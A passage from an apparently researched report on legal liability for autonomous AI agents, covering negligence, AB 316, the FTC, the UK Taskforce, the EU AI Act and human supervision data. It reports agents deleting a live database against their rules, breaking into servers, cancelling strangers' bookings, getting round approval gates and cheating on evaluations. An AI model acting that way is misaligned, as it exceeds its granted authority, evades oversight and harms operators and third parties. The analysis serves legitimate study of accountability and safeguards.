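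A German court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users can check for themselves and generally know not to trust AI output blindly. The court rejected both points and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier cautions that the effect on Google depends on whether the ruling holds.

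Neither case involved an agent that deleted data or spent money, but the reasoning extends to such agents fairly easily. Only someone who sees the output and has time to act on it can check it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car, and has some control over the risk, with a hospital patient who does not know that staff are using AI and has almost none. Ayres and Balkin expect users to verify a language model's statements about other people before publishing them. The duty to check therefore falls mainly on whoever uses the output, and an operator's failure to check gives the outsider another ground for suing.

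### When the vendor is its customer's agent

In *Mobley v Workday*, the alleged agent is a company, Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. One rejection arrived before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday under federal discrimination statutes that cover employers' agents as well as employers.

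Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the central claims to proceed. She reasoned that, on the facts Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting candidates, and its software took part in the decisions rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. Lin warned that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could gut discrimination law. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither order found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

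The agency ruling depends on the wording of those statutes, so it does not automatically apply to negligence claims. But its reasoning makes it harder for a vendor to shift blame to its customers, because the vendor more closely resembles the customer's agent as its software makes more of the decision. The customer can still be sued along with the vendor.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

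In October 2025, California enacted Assembly Bill 316, which added *Civil Code section 1714.46* with effect from 1 January 2026. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section still allows a defendant to raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and to present other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contained the ban but not these provisions when Assembly Member Krell introduced it that January. According to the Legislature's floor analysis, amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The table applies the final wording to arguments that an operator or vendor might make.

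| Argument | Position under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent acted by itself, so we are not liable | Barred |
| The agent was 30 per cent to blame | Probably barred, since software is neither a person nor, in the usual legal sense, an entity |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm | Open |
| The harm would have happened anyway | Open |
| Another company's default setting was partly to blame | Open |
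| The plaintiff misconfigured or misused the agent | Open |

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A plaintiff must still prove carelessness, a defect or some other ground for liability. Courts will also have to separate the barred argument about autonomy from the permitted one about foreseeability. A defendant who says that no reasonable person would have expected an agent to break into a server is relying on the agent's independence, even without using the word "autonomous". The better reading is probably that defendants may use the agent's unpredictability to show they were not careless, but may not treat its independent action as a separate cause that relieves them of responsibility.

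AB 316 barely limits the "user error" defense. If an operator sues a vendor over a database the agent deleted, the vendor cannot blame the agent but can still blame the operator's settings. If a third party sues, the vendor can point to those settings to shift part of the loss onto the operator.

### Ferguson's position at the FTC

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has rejected the autonomy argument without new legislation. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing AI tools as if they were people. He said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, called these remarks the administration's clearest message yet on liability for autonomous agents.

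Ferguson also said that where AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. That does not fit every incident, since the PocketOS agent broke its written rules while staying within the access its token gave it, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. Ferguson's argument is stronger if it rests on access, because a person or company supplied that access whether or not the agent followed instructions.

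He has not proposed that developers pay for everything their models do. As an FTC commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. He thought a company selling a tool with lawful uses should answer for a customer's deception only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer would do.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that distort their AI systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the proposal confirms that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. The proposal is not final, and it does not address agents that delete data or enter other people's systems. Injured people cannot sue under Section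 5 themselves, so Ferguson's view would help them only through FTC enforcement.

The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents. Some of the gaps concern intent. For example, Georgetown's Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the main federal hacking statute applies only when a person gains access intentionally, which is hard to prove against an operator who never wanted a break-in.

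### The gym waiting list under these rules

Australian law would govern the real gym dispute, but suppose it had happened in California. The agent made the class bookings at Andrew Bird's request, so they count as his. The agent also cancelled the other customer's place. Apparent authority to do that would have to come from something that customer did, and they had done nothing to suggest that Bird's agent spoke for them. The gym should therefore restore the place, even though its software accepted the cancellation.

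The gym could also have a contract claim against Bird. If his membership terms prohibited interfering with other people's bookings, he broke them. His lack of intent would not matter, because liability for breaching such a term does not usually depend on fault.

The other customer has no contract with Bird and would have to show that Bird committed a wrong. AB 316 would stop Bird from arguing that the agent removed the customer autonomously. He could not argue that the customer should have checked, because the customer had nothing to check. If a court applied vicarious liability by analogy, it would consider how it would treat a human assistant who had cancelled a stranger's place to test the system. That assistant would have been acting for Bird and trying to answer his question about the waiting list.

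Bird could argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but his agent had just told him that it could get round the gym's booking limit. He could also blame the gym's software and the makers of OpenClaw, which might reduce his share of any damages. His best defence may be that courts rarely award damages for a lost place in a queue. That defence would not work if the agent had cancelled a stranger's medical appointment and delayed their treatment. In a negligence claim, the patient would have to prove that Bird himself was careless. The most plausible argument would be that he let the agent keep acting on a live booking system without his approval after it had already bypassed one limit.

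## What counts as reasonable care when an agent runs unsupervised?

If Andrew Bird's agent had cancelled a stranger's medical appointment, the patient would have had to prove that Bird himself was careless, even though he did not see the cancellation beforehand. Negligence law allows for this, because carelessness often comes well before the harm. A mechanic who leaves a wheel loose is negligent even if the wheel comes off 50 miles away. When nobody watches an agent work, a claimant will usually have to show that somebody was careless in building the agent, setting it up or deciding to let it run.

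### The steps of a negligence claim

Suppose a clinic has an agent remove duplicate entries overnight from a booking system shared with other clinics. The agent deletes another clinic's appointments, and one of that clinic's patients misses an injection and becomes seriously ill. She has no contract with the clinic that ran the agent or with anyone who made it.

She must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. This should not be difficult against the clinic, which knew that other clinics' patients depended on the system. It would be harder if she had lost only money, because English and American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for that in negligence. It is also harder against companies further from the harm. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty owed to an indeterminate class of people. A company that sells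 booking agents to clinics can easily foresee harm to patients, but the company that trained the underlying general-purpose model may never have thought about clinics.

The patient must then show a breach, meaning the defendant did less than a reasonable person in its position would have done, given what it knew or should have known at the time. She would ask the clinic why the agent's login could delete other clinics' bookings, and she would ask the agent's developer how it tested the agent and whether it considered blocking bulk deletions.

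What the claimant must prove about causation depends on which failing she alleges. If she says somebody should have watched overnight, she must show that a watcher would have noticed the deletion in time to stop it. If she says the login was too broad, she must show only that a narrower one would have blocked the deletion, which is usually easier. Claimants therefore have a practical reason to challenge the settings rather than the lack of supervision.

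Liability also requires that the harm be of a foreseeable kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, an agent that deletes duplicates might foreseeably delete the wrong entries, whatever its reasoning.

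### When a precaution is worth its cost

Breach is the hardest of these steps to pin down, because almost any accident looks avoidable afterwards. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that a person must take a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. He thought it fair to require an attendant during working hours, so the owner could not recover its full loss. The formula can therefore count against a claimant who left its own property unattended, as well as a defendant who endangered someone else's.

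To apply it to an agent, suppose that each action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive mistake and that such a mistake costs $500,000. Suppose also that a restricted credential costs $2,000 to set up and would block nine in ten of these mistakes. If p is the chance of a mistake in one action, the chance of getting through n actions safely is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

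| Actions in the run | Chance of a destructive mistake | Expected loss | Expected loss with the restricted credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | $50 | $5 |
| 200 | 2% | $9,900 | $1,000 |
| 5,000 | 39% | $196,700 | $24,400 |

The credential's cost should be weighed against the expected loss it removes. For a single action, the credential removes $45 of expected loss, so going without it would not be careless. It removes about $8,900 for 200 actions and about $172,000 for 5,000. On these figures, the credential starts to pay for itself at about 45 actions.

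Nobody knows the value of p for a given agent, and courts seldom do this arithmetic. But the result for the long run does not depend much on the estimate of p. If mistakes were a hundred times rarer, the credential would still reduce expected losses over 5,000 actions by slightly more than its $2,000 cost. L also has to include other people's losses, because an operator that counts only the loss of its own data will underestimate the care it owes them.

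### Why longer runs make harm easier to foresee

The 39 per cent figure assumes that every action is equally risky and that mistakes are independent of one another. Neither assumption is realistic. Reading a file destroys nothing, and the danger is probably concentrated in a few moments, such as when the PocketOS agent found a credential that did not match. Mistakes also cluster, because an agent that wrongly believes it is working on a test system may act on that belief many times. If destructive mistakes came in bursts of five, with the same average rate, the chance of at least one burst in 5,000 actions would be about 10 per cent, though each burst might do more damage than a single mistake.

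Errors can be linked across customers too. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns insurers that one defect in a widely used model could affect thousands of users at once. The formula therefore predicts the risk of any particular run poorly. It is still right about the direction of the risk, because adding actions can never reduce the chance that at least one of them goes wrong.

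English judges weigh the likelihood of harm without using a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman on the road outside a ground. Balls had left the ground only about six times in some 30 years, and the House of Lords held that a reasonable club could ignore such a small risk. An operator might say the same about one action by a well-tested agent, but could hardly say it about a run of 5,000 actions by an agent that can delete a live database.

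Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a defendant cannot use it to deny foreseeability. This is persuasive only if the kind of harm is specified first. One way to specify it is to look at what the agent has access to. An agent that can spend money might foreseeably spend it badly, and one that can delete records might delete the wrong ones. This approach does not settle Alice's case, because her agent broke into a server she had never given it access to.

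### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The Taskforce's legal statement of 7 July 2026 is the most detailed attempt to apply these rules to AI in English law. Lavy and five colleagues drafted it in consultation with eight outside experts. It does not bind any court, and according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), it expressly warns readers not to rely on it for any particular set of facts. Judges may still find it persuasive, since few AI cases have reached them. Whittaker, one of the eight experts, notes that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The statement covers only unintended harm, and it leaves out data protection and the formation of contracts by AI.

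Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that, in the definition of AI as "a technology that is autonomous", the word "autonomous" refers to three features: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, reasoning that people cannot see into, and users' limited control over the output. The definition does not depend on how the system was built, so it should cover future agents as well as present ones.

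The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and negligence law to apply where contracts don't. It thinks developers of narrow applications and careless users are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. In one of its examples, the developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable, because it cannot foresee or test every use.

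The Taskforce suggests that a developer who has issued updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This seems to penalise companies for issuing fixes, but A&O Shearman replies that a company which withheld a fix would increase the chance of harm, and would look careless if a court found that it owed a duty anyway.

#### Autonomous acts and supervision

For acts that an AI system performs autonomously, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that the developer, the operator or both would be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places this passage in the discussion of causation, which concerns whether the system's own act breaks the chain between a defendant's conduct and the harm. On that reading, the claimant must still prove a duty and a breach, although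 the passage sounds close to strict liability when read alone. The defendant loses only the argument that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation.

The Taskforce adds that much depends on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and the supervision that somebody exercised or should have exercised. Because of the words "should have", an operator who leaves an agent unsupervised cannot rely on the fact that it was not watching. That does not mean somebody must watch everything, since an agent that can only draft replies may need little supervision, while one that can delete a company's records may need a great deal.

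Lawyers have drawn different lessons about the most autonomous systems from the statement. Pinsent Masons concludes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce concedes courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the existing law. Both may be right, because greater autonomy gives a developer more reason to take precautions but also makes it harder for a claimant to identify the precaution that would have prevented a particular act.

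#### Several causes, and duties that nobody can hand over

The but-for test can fail when several careless parties contribute to one harm. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) recounts the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one with human staff and one using AI. Each carelessly discharges the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push pollution over a threshold. The problem is clearer if three companies' agents flood a booking service with requests, and any two would have been enough to crash it. Each company can truthfully say that the crash would have happened without its agent. A court could still hold each careless company liable under the principle of "material contribution to damage".

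*Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) set a different rule for cases where science cannot establish which of several exposures to asbestos caused a worker's cancer. In those cases, it is enough that a defendant's breach materially increased the risk. The Taskforce sees no reason why courts could not use either approach for AI. But no court has yet applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so it may not help a company that has lost a database.

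In a few relationships, the defendant's own care does not affect its liability. A hospital has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, so it remains liable if a contractor does the work badly. The Taskforce thinks that an NHS trust would have to compensate a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step. The trust could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. These duties are rare, and an ordinary business running a coding agent is unlikely to owe one to strangers.

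#### When the injured person was careless too

Contributory negligence is only a partial defence. An English court sets the reduction in damages by looking at how careless the claimant was and how far that carelessness contributed to the harm. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's example of the driver on a hazardous AI-planned route, in which a private user knowingly crosses soft, tidal sands and then claims the cost of recovering the stuck vehicle.

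The Taskforce thinks courts are less likely to find contributory negligence in private users than in commercial ones. How far the claimant verified the AI's output will also matter. A business that let an agent run for 5,000 actions with an unrestricted credential could therefore expect reduced damages if it sued a vendor over its own lost data. A driver who arrived to collect a PocketOS customer's car had nothing to verify, so contributory negligence would not affect any claim the driver had.

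### Choosing precautions before the run

If nobody will review each action an agent takes, the operator has to exercise most of its care before the agent runs. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that when a chatbot makes a false statement, the Taskforce would look for carelessness in the chatbot's design, testing and deployment rather than in the statement itself. Courts could treat an agent's deletions similarly and ask what decisions made them possible.

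Restricting an agent's permissions reduces P. The clinic could have given its agent a login confined to its own bookings, and the agent's judgement about other clinics' entries would then have mattered much less. Limits and backups reduce L. A payment system that refuses anything over £500 caps each bad purchase, though the operator also needs a cap on the total. If an independent backup cut the loss in the worked example from $500,000 to $20,000, the expected loss from 5,000 actions would fall from $196,700 to about $7,900, even if the agent made as many mistakes. But a backup cannot retrieve leaked data or restore the health of someone who has missed an injection.

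If mistakes are independent, pausing an agent every 200 actions leaves the chance of at least one mistake in 5,000 actions unchanged at 39 per cent. A pause helps when somebody can see and correct an error before the next stage, or when the next action can't be reversed. An operator would therefore do better to require approval for permanent deletions or large payments than after a fixed number of steps. The agent must be unable to continue without that approval, or it may find a way round it, as the coding agent in IMDA's real case did.

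Cost alone does not rule out reviewing every action. Reviewing 5,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take nearly 42 hours and cost $2,500 at an assumed $60 an hour. Under the Hand formula, that expense would be justified if the reviewer caught even a small share of the mistakes. But a person might not be able to stay alert for that long.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not authorise an agent capable of serious harm without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. Revocation is easy to neglect. An operator who notices a problem needs to know which credentials to cancel and whether other agents will continue the task. Sometimes reasonable care may mean not using an agent at all.

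Developers make similar choices when they test a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *AI liability enters the real world*, Penningtons Manches Cooper expects disputes after such incidents to depend on whether the company imposed adequate controls, monitored the system and kept enough human oversight. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The case may show what an American court expects of a developer before a test begins.

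### What the EU AI Act requires of operators

Negligence leaves operators to work out what care requires, whereas the EU's AI Act lists duties for those who use "high-risk" systems. The category includes AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The Act calls operators "deployers", and *Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires them to:

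- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to others, including the authorities;
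- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The duty to suspend means that following the instructions is not always enough. Oversight also has to work in practice. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, showing this takes a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, not just an organisation chart.

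None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment also softened a duty covering all AI systems. Operators must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure it.

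Many agents will fall outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports the Commission's draft view that a system does not fall under the list of high-risk uses if its intended purpose is not on it. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but an ordinary coding agent or one that books gym classes probably would not. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary in *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*.

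*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU AI Act. It advises providers to begin by listing everything the agent can do, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Operators not covered by the Act could use the same list to decide which permissions to remove.

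The Act is meant to prevent harm and does not specify who must compensate a victim. A claimant might cite a breach of Article 26 as evidence of carelessness, and an operator might cite compliance in its defence, but national law would determine how much weight either carried.

### Losses that careful operators leave behind

Victims can recover damages in negligence only when somebody failed to take reasonable care. If 1,000 operators each installed the restricted credential from the worked example and then ran an agent for 5,000 actions, about 49 of them would still suffer or cause a $500,000 loss. None of the 49 was careless if every further precaution would have cost more than it saved. Unless a contract, a non-delegable duty or a product liability rule applies, the Taskforce says "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the victim bears the loss.

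In a 2025 policy brief, the European think tank interface argues that claimants will struggle to prove that harm was preventable when an agent's decisions are inherently unpredictable. It proposes shifting responsibility towards developers as users lose control, much as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability away from the person in the car. Others would go further and impose liability without proof of carelessness.

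Defenders of negligence liability reply that the standard of care rises as people learn. Blycha and colleagues argue that operators should already know about this kind of harm, because there are published cases of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions. Before the PocketOS deletion, a small company might reasonably have overlooked a powerful token in an unrelated file, but that excuse is weaker now. Precautions also become easier to take. Since Railway extended its deletion delay to the programming interface, its customers have had that protection without building it themselves, and other hosting companies will find it harder to justify leaving it out.

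This reply is strongest for accidents that keep happening in much the same way. It helps the first victim of a new kind of failure less, because a court judges the defendant by what people knew at the time. It also wouldn't help strangers harmed by any of the 49 careful operators, unless new knowledge or cheaper safeguards had made another precaution worth taking before the run.

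## Can a person supervise an agent through a long run?

A company that blames an operator for poor supervision assumes that an attentive person could have spotted the harmful action and stopped it. That is plausible for a run of 20 actions, but for a run of several hundred it depends on how long agents work between interventions and how well people judge the actions they are asked to approve. Most of the evidence on both comes from companies that sell agents, and nearly all of it concerns coding.

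### How long agents work

The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and people often misread them. METR gives agents software tasks and estimates how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than a person, so 12 hours of human work might take an agent three or four.

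AI agents' time horizons, measured by how long a person would take to do the tasks they can finish, are growing quickly. METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted the model's attempts at cheating as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it considered neither figure robust.

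A 50 per cent success rate is also poor for work that nobody checks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026 METR put the length of task that the best public models can complete at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success, but only about 1.5 hours for 80 per cent. An operator who uses the 12-hour figure to justify leaving an agent alone is relying on a task length at which the agent fails half the time.

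In everyday use, agents mostly work in short bursts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the extreme turns grew much longer. The longest one in a thousand lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

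*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from one week in June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, and one in ten lasted more than six and a half minutes. One session in ten lasted about three hours or longer, but in a typical session with several turns, the agent spent most of the time waiting for the user.

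These figures probably understate the runs that matter most for liability. Anthropic counted only interactive sessions, which leaves out agents that run on a schedule or inside other software. Heavy users also run several agents at once. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation work 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. To watch all of that work live, every researcher would have to spend the whole day following about three agents at once. Yet the agents still need people. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed only 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

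### From approving to interrupting

During the period that Anthropic studied, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, though users could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

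Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from vetting each step to watching for trouble, which seems partly right. But users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Interruptions therefore show that the user was watching, but not that they would have recognised a dangerous command. The comparison also has a selection problem, since anyone who gets through 750 sessions in a few months is an unusually heavy user and may have been bolder from the start.

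Interrupting an agent also works only when the harm unfolds slowly. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database in nine seconds, and a founder watching the screen would have learned of the deletion only as it happened. Sometimes the agent itself stops to ask a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent asks only when it detects that it is uncertain, and the PocketOS agent deleted the database without asking.

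Supervision is also less common on harder tasks. When customers' agents acted through Anthropic's programming interface, some human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic made these classifications with its own model and could not see any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

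Approval prompts avoid the timing problem because the agent has to wait for an answer, but they help only if the person reads them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes Anthropic's early 2026 figure that users approved 93 per cent of prompts; by August the figure was 97 per cent.

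A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and approving them is correct. By contrast, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when the agent presented a plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. People do object to decisions they understand and care about, but individual commands seldom present them with such decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Deleting a storage volume to fix a mismatched credential is a decision about how to do it.

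Anthropic also tested attention directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

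Anthropic also tested the same commands on "auto mode", a feature in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 and missed 110.

The 13.6 per cent calls for caution because Anthropic was testing a feature it sells, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A founder looking at a command that would delete her customers' bookings would presumably do better. The decline over a session is also weaker evidence of tiredness than it looks, because the totals imply one dangerous command per tester. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who reached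 50 prompts may have been clicking through fastest from the start.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is less controlled, because users chose their own mode and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

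Psychologists described both problems long before AI agents existed. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. Later researchers studying cockpit automation used "complacency" for a related failing, in which people who have other work to do check a machine less when it has been consistently reliable. These findings make Anthropic's result unsurprising, though they don't measure how often a programmer in 2026 will miss a bad command.

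Checking the finished work can't replace supervising the agent during the run, because it comes too late to prevent a deletion. Many developers also sometimes skip this check, according to the SonarSource survey in TechTarget.

### The time needed to review a four-hour run

Liu and colleagues report an average of 7.6 tool calls (commands, file edits and similar actions) and 396 seconds per turn. At that pace, an operator who tried to review everything an agent did in four hours would have to check about 69 actions for each hour of the run. The medians, four calls and 63 seconds, suggest about 230 an hour. The slower pace is probably more accurate for a long run, because long turns count for more in the averages.

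The time needed to review each action depends on how thorough the review is. A quick look might take 30 seconds. Anthropic found that each user prompt led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, or roughly 240 words per action. Reading all of that output at an assumed 240 words a minute would take about one minute per action, without opening any of the files the agent consulted.

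| | Slower pace | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 69 | 227 |
| Actions in four hours | 276 | 908 |
| Time to glance at each (30 seconds) | 2.3 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Time to read all the output (1 minute per action) | 4.6 hours | 15.1 hours |

One person could just about keep up with one slow agent by glancing at each action, but would have less than half their time left for anything else. Reading the output properly would take longer than the run itself. With three agents working at once, glancing at each action would take 6.9 hours for every four hours the agents ran.

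The reviewer would also miss most of the mistakes that mattered. In the earlier example of a 5,000-action run, a reviewer who caught 5 per cent of mistakes would lower the chance of at least one getting through only from 39 to 38 per cent. That reduction would still be worth the reviewer's wages, but the restricted credential cost less and reduced the expected loss by more than 20 times as much.

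Reviewing fewer actions is more promising. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions taken through its programming interface as irreversible. At that rate, a four-hour run would include between two and seven irreversible actions, few enough for a person to think about each one. But they are hard to pick out. At Railway, whether a customer could undo a deletion depended on the route the command took, and neither the agent nor a reviewer could have told from the command alone whether the deletion was reversible.

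### Is it the user's fault for not watching?

Someone who turns on automatic approval should arguably answer for the result, because they have swapped a safeguard for convenience, usually knowingly. Claude Code's setting for skipping every check has the words "dangerously skip permissions" in its name, which is a clear warning. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Users also have options between approving everything and approving nothing. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when necessary, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

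Vendors, however, sell these products for unattended work. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which Anthropic published when it launched auto mode in March 2026, described the drawback of constant approvals as "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". The August announcement promoted leaving models running for hours and gave the example of a customer whose research agents work overnight. A vendor that advertises unattended runs can hardly fault a customer for not watching one.

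The default setting also matters. Until August 2026, a Claude Code user had to opt out of approving each action. Since 14 August, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and small-team plans have started in auto mode, so a user can lose manual approval without choosing to give it up. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice identifies a specific danger and a way to avoid it, unlike a general disclaimer, so a user who ignored it while working on a live database would be in a weak position. The advice would have helped PocketOS less, because its agent was supposed to be working in a test environment.

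In a business, the person running an agent may not have chosen how closely to supervise it. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster give AI too much latitude. An employer that expects one engineer to run four agents has decided that nobody will read most of what the agents do.

On this evidence, it is fair to hold operators responsible for starting a run with broad access, but much less fair to blame them for missing the 700th command. If typical reviewers stop about one dangerous command in seven, it is also hard to show that a review would probably have prevented the loss, unless the command was one that a careful person could not have missed.

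A vendor that has published figures on how badly people review prompts will find it awkward to argue that an operator suing over its own lost data should have caught the mistake by reading the prompts. If the agent harmed a stranger, the stranger can use the same figures against the operator, which had good reason to know that a person clicking "approve" was poor protection and that it needed to limit what the agent could access.

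## How do juries and the public split blame between a person and a machine?

No court seems to have reached a verdict yet on whether someone should have read an agent's 700th command. Courts have heard the same argument about driving automation, because most cars that steer themselves still need a person to watch the road and take over. After a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel but not the company that built the system. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, a jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and still ordered the manufacturer to pay $243 million.

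### The Uber crash in Tempe

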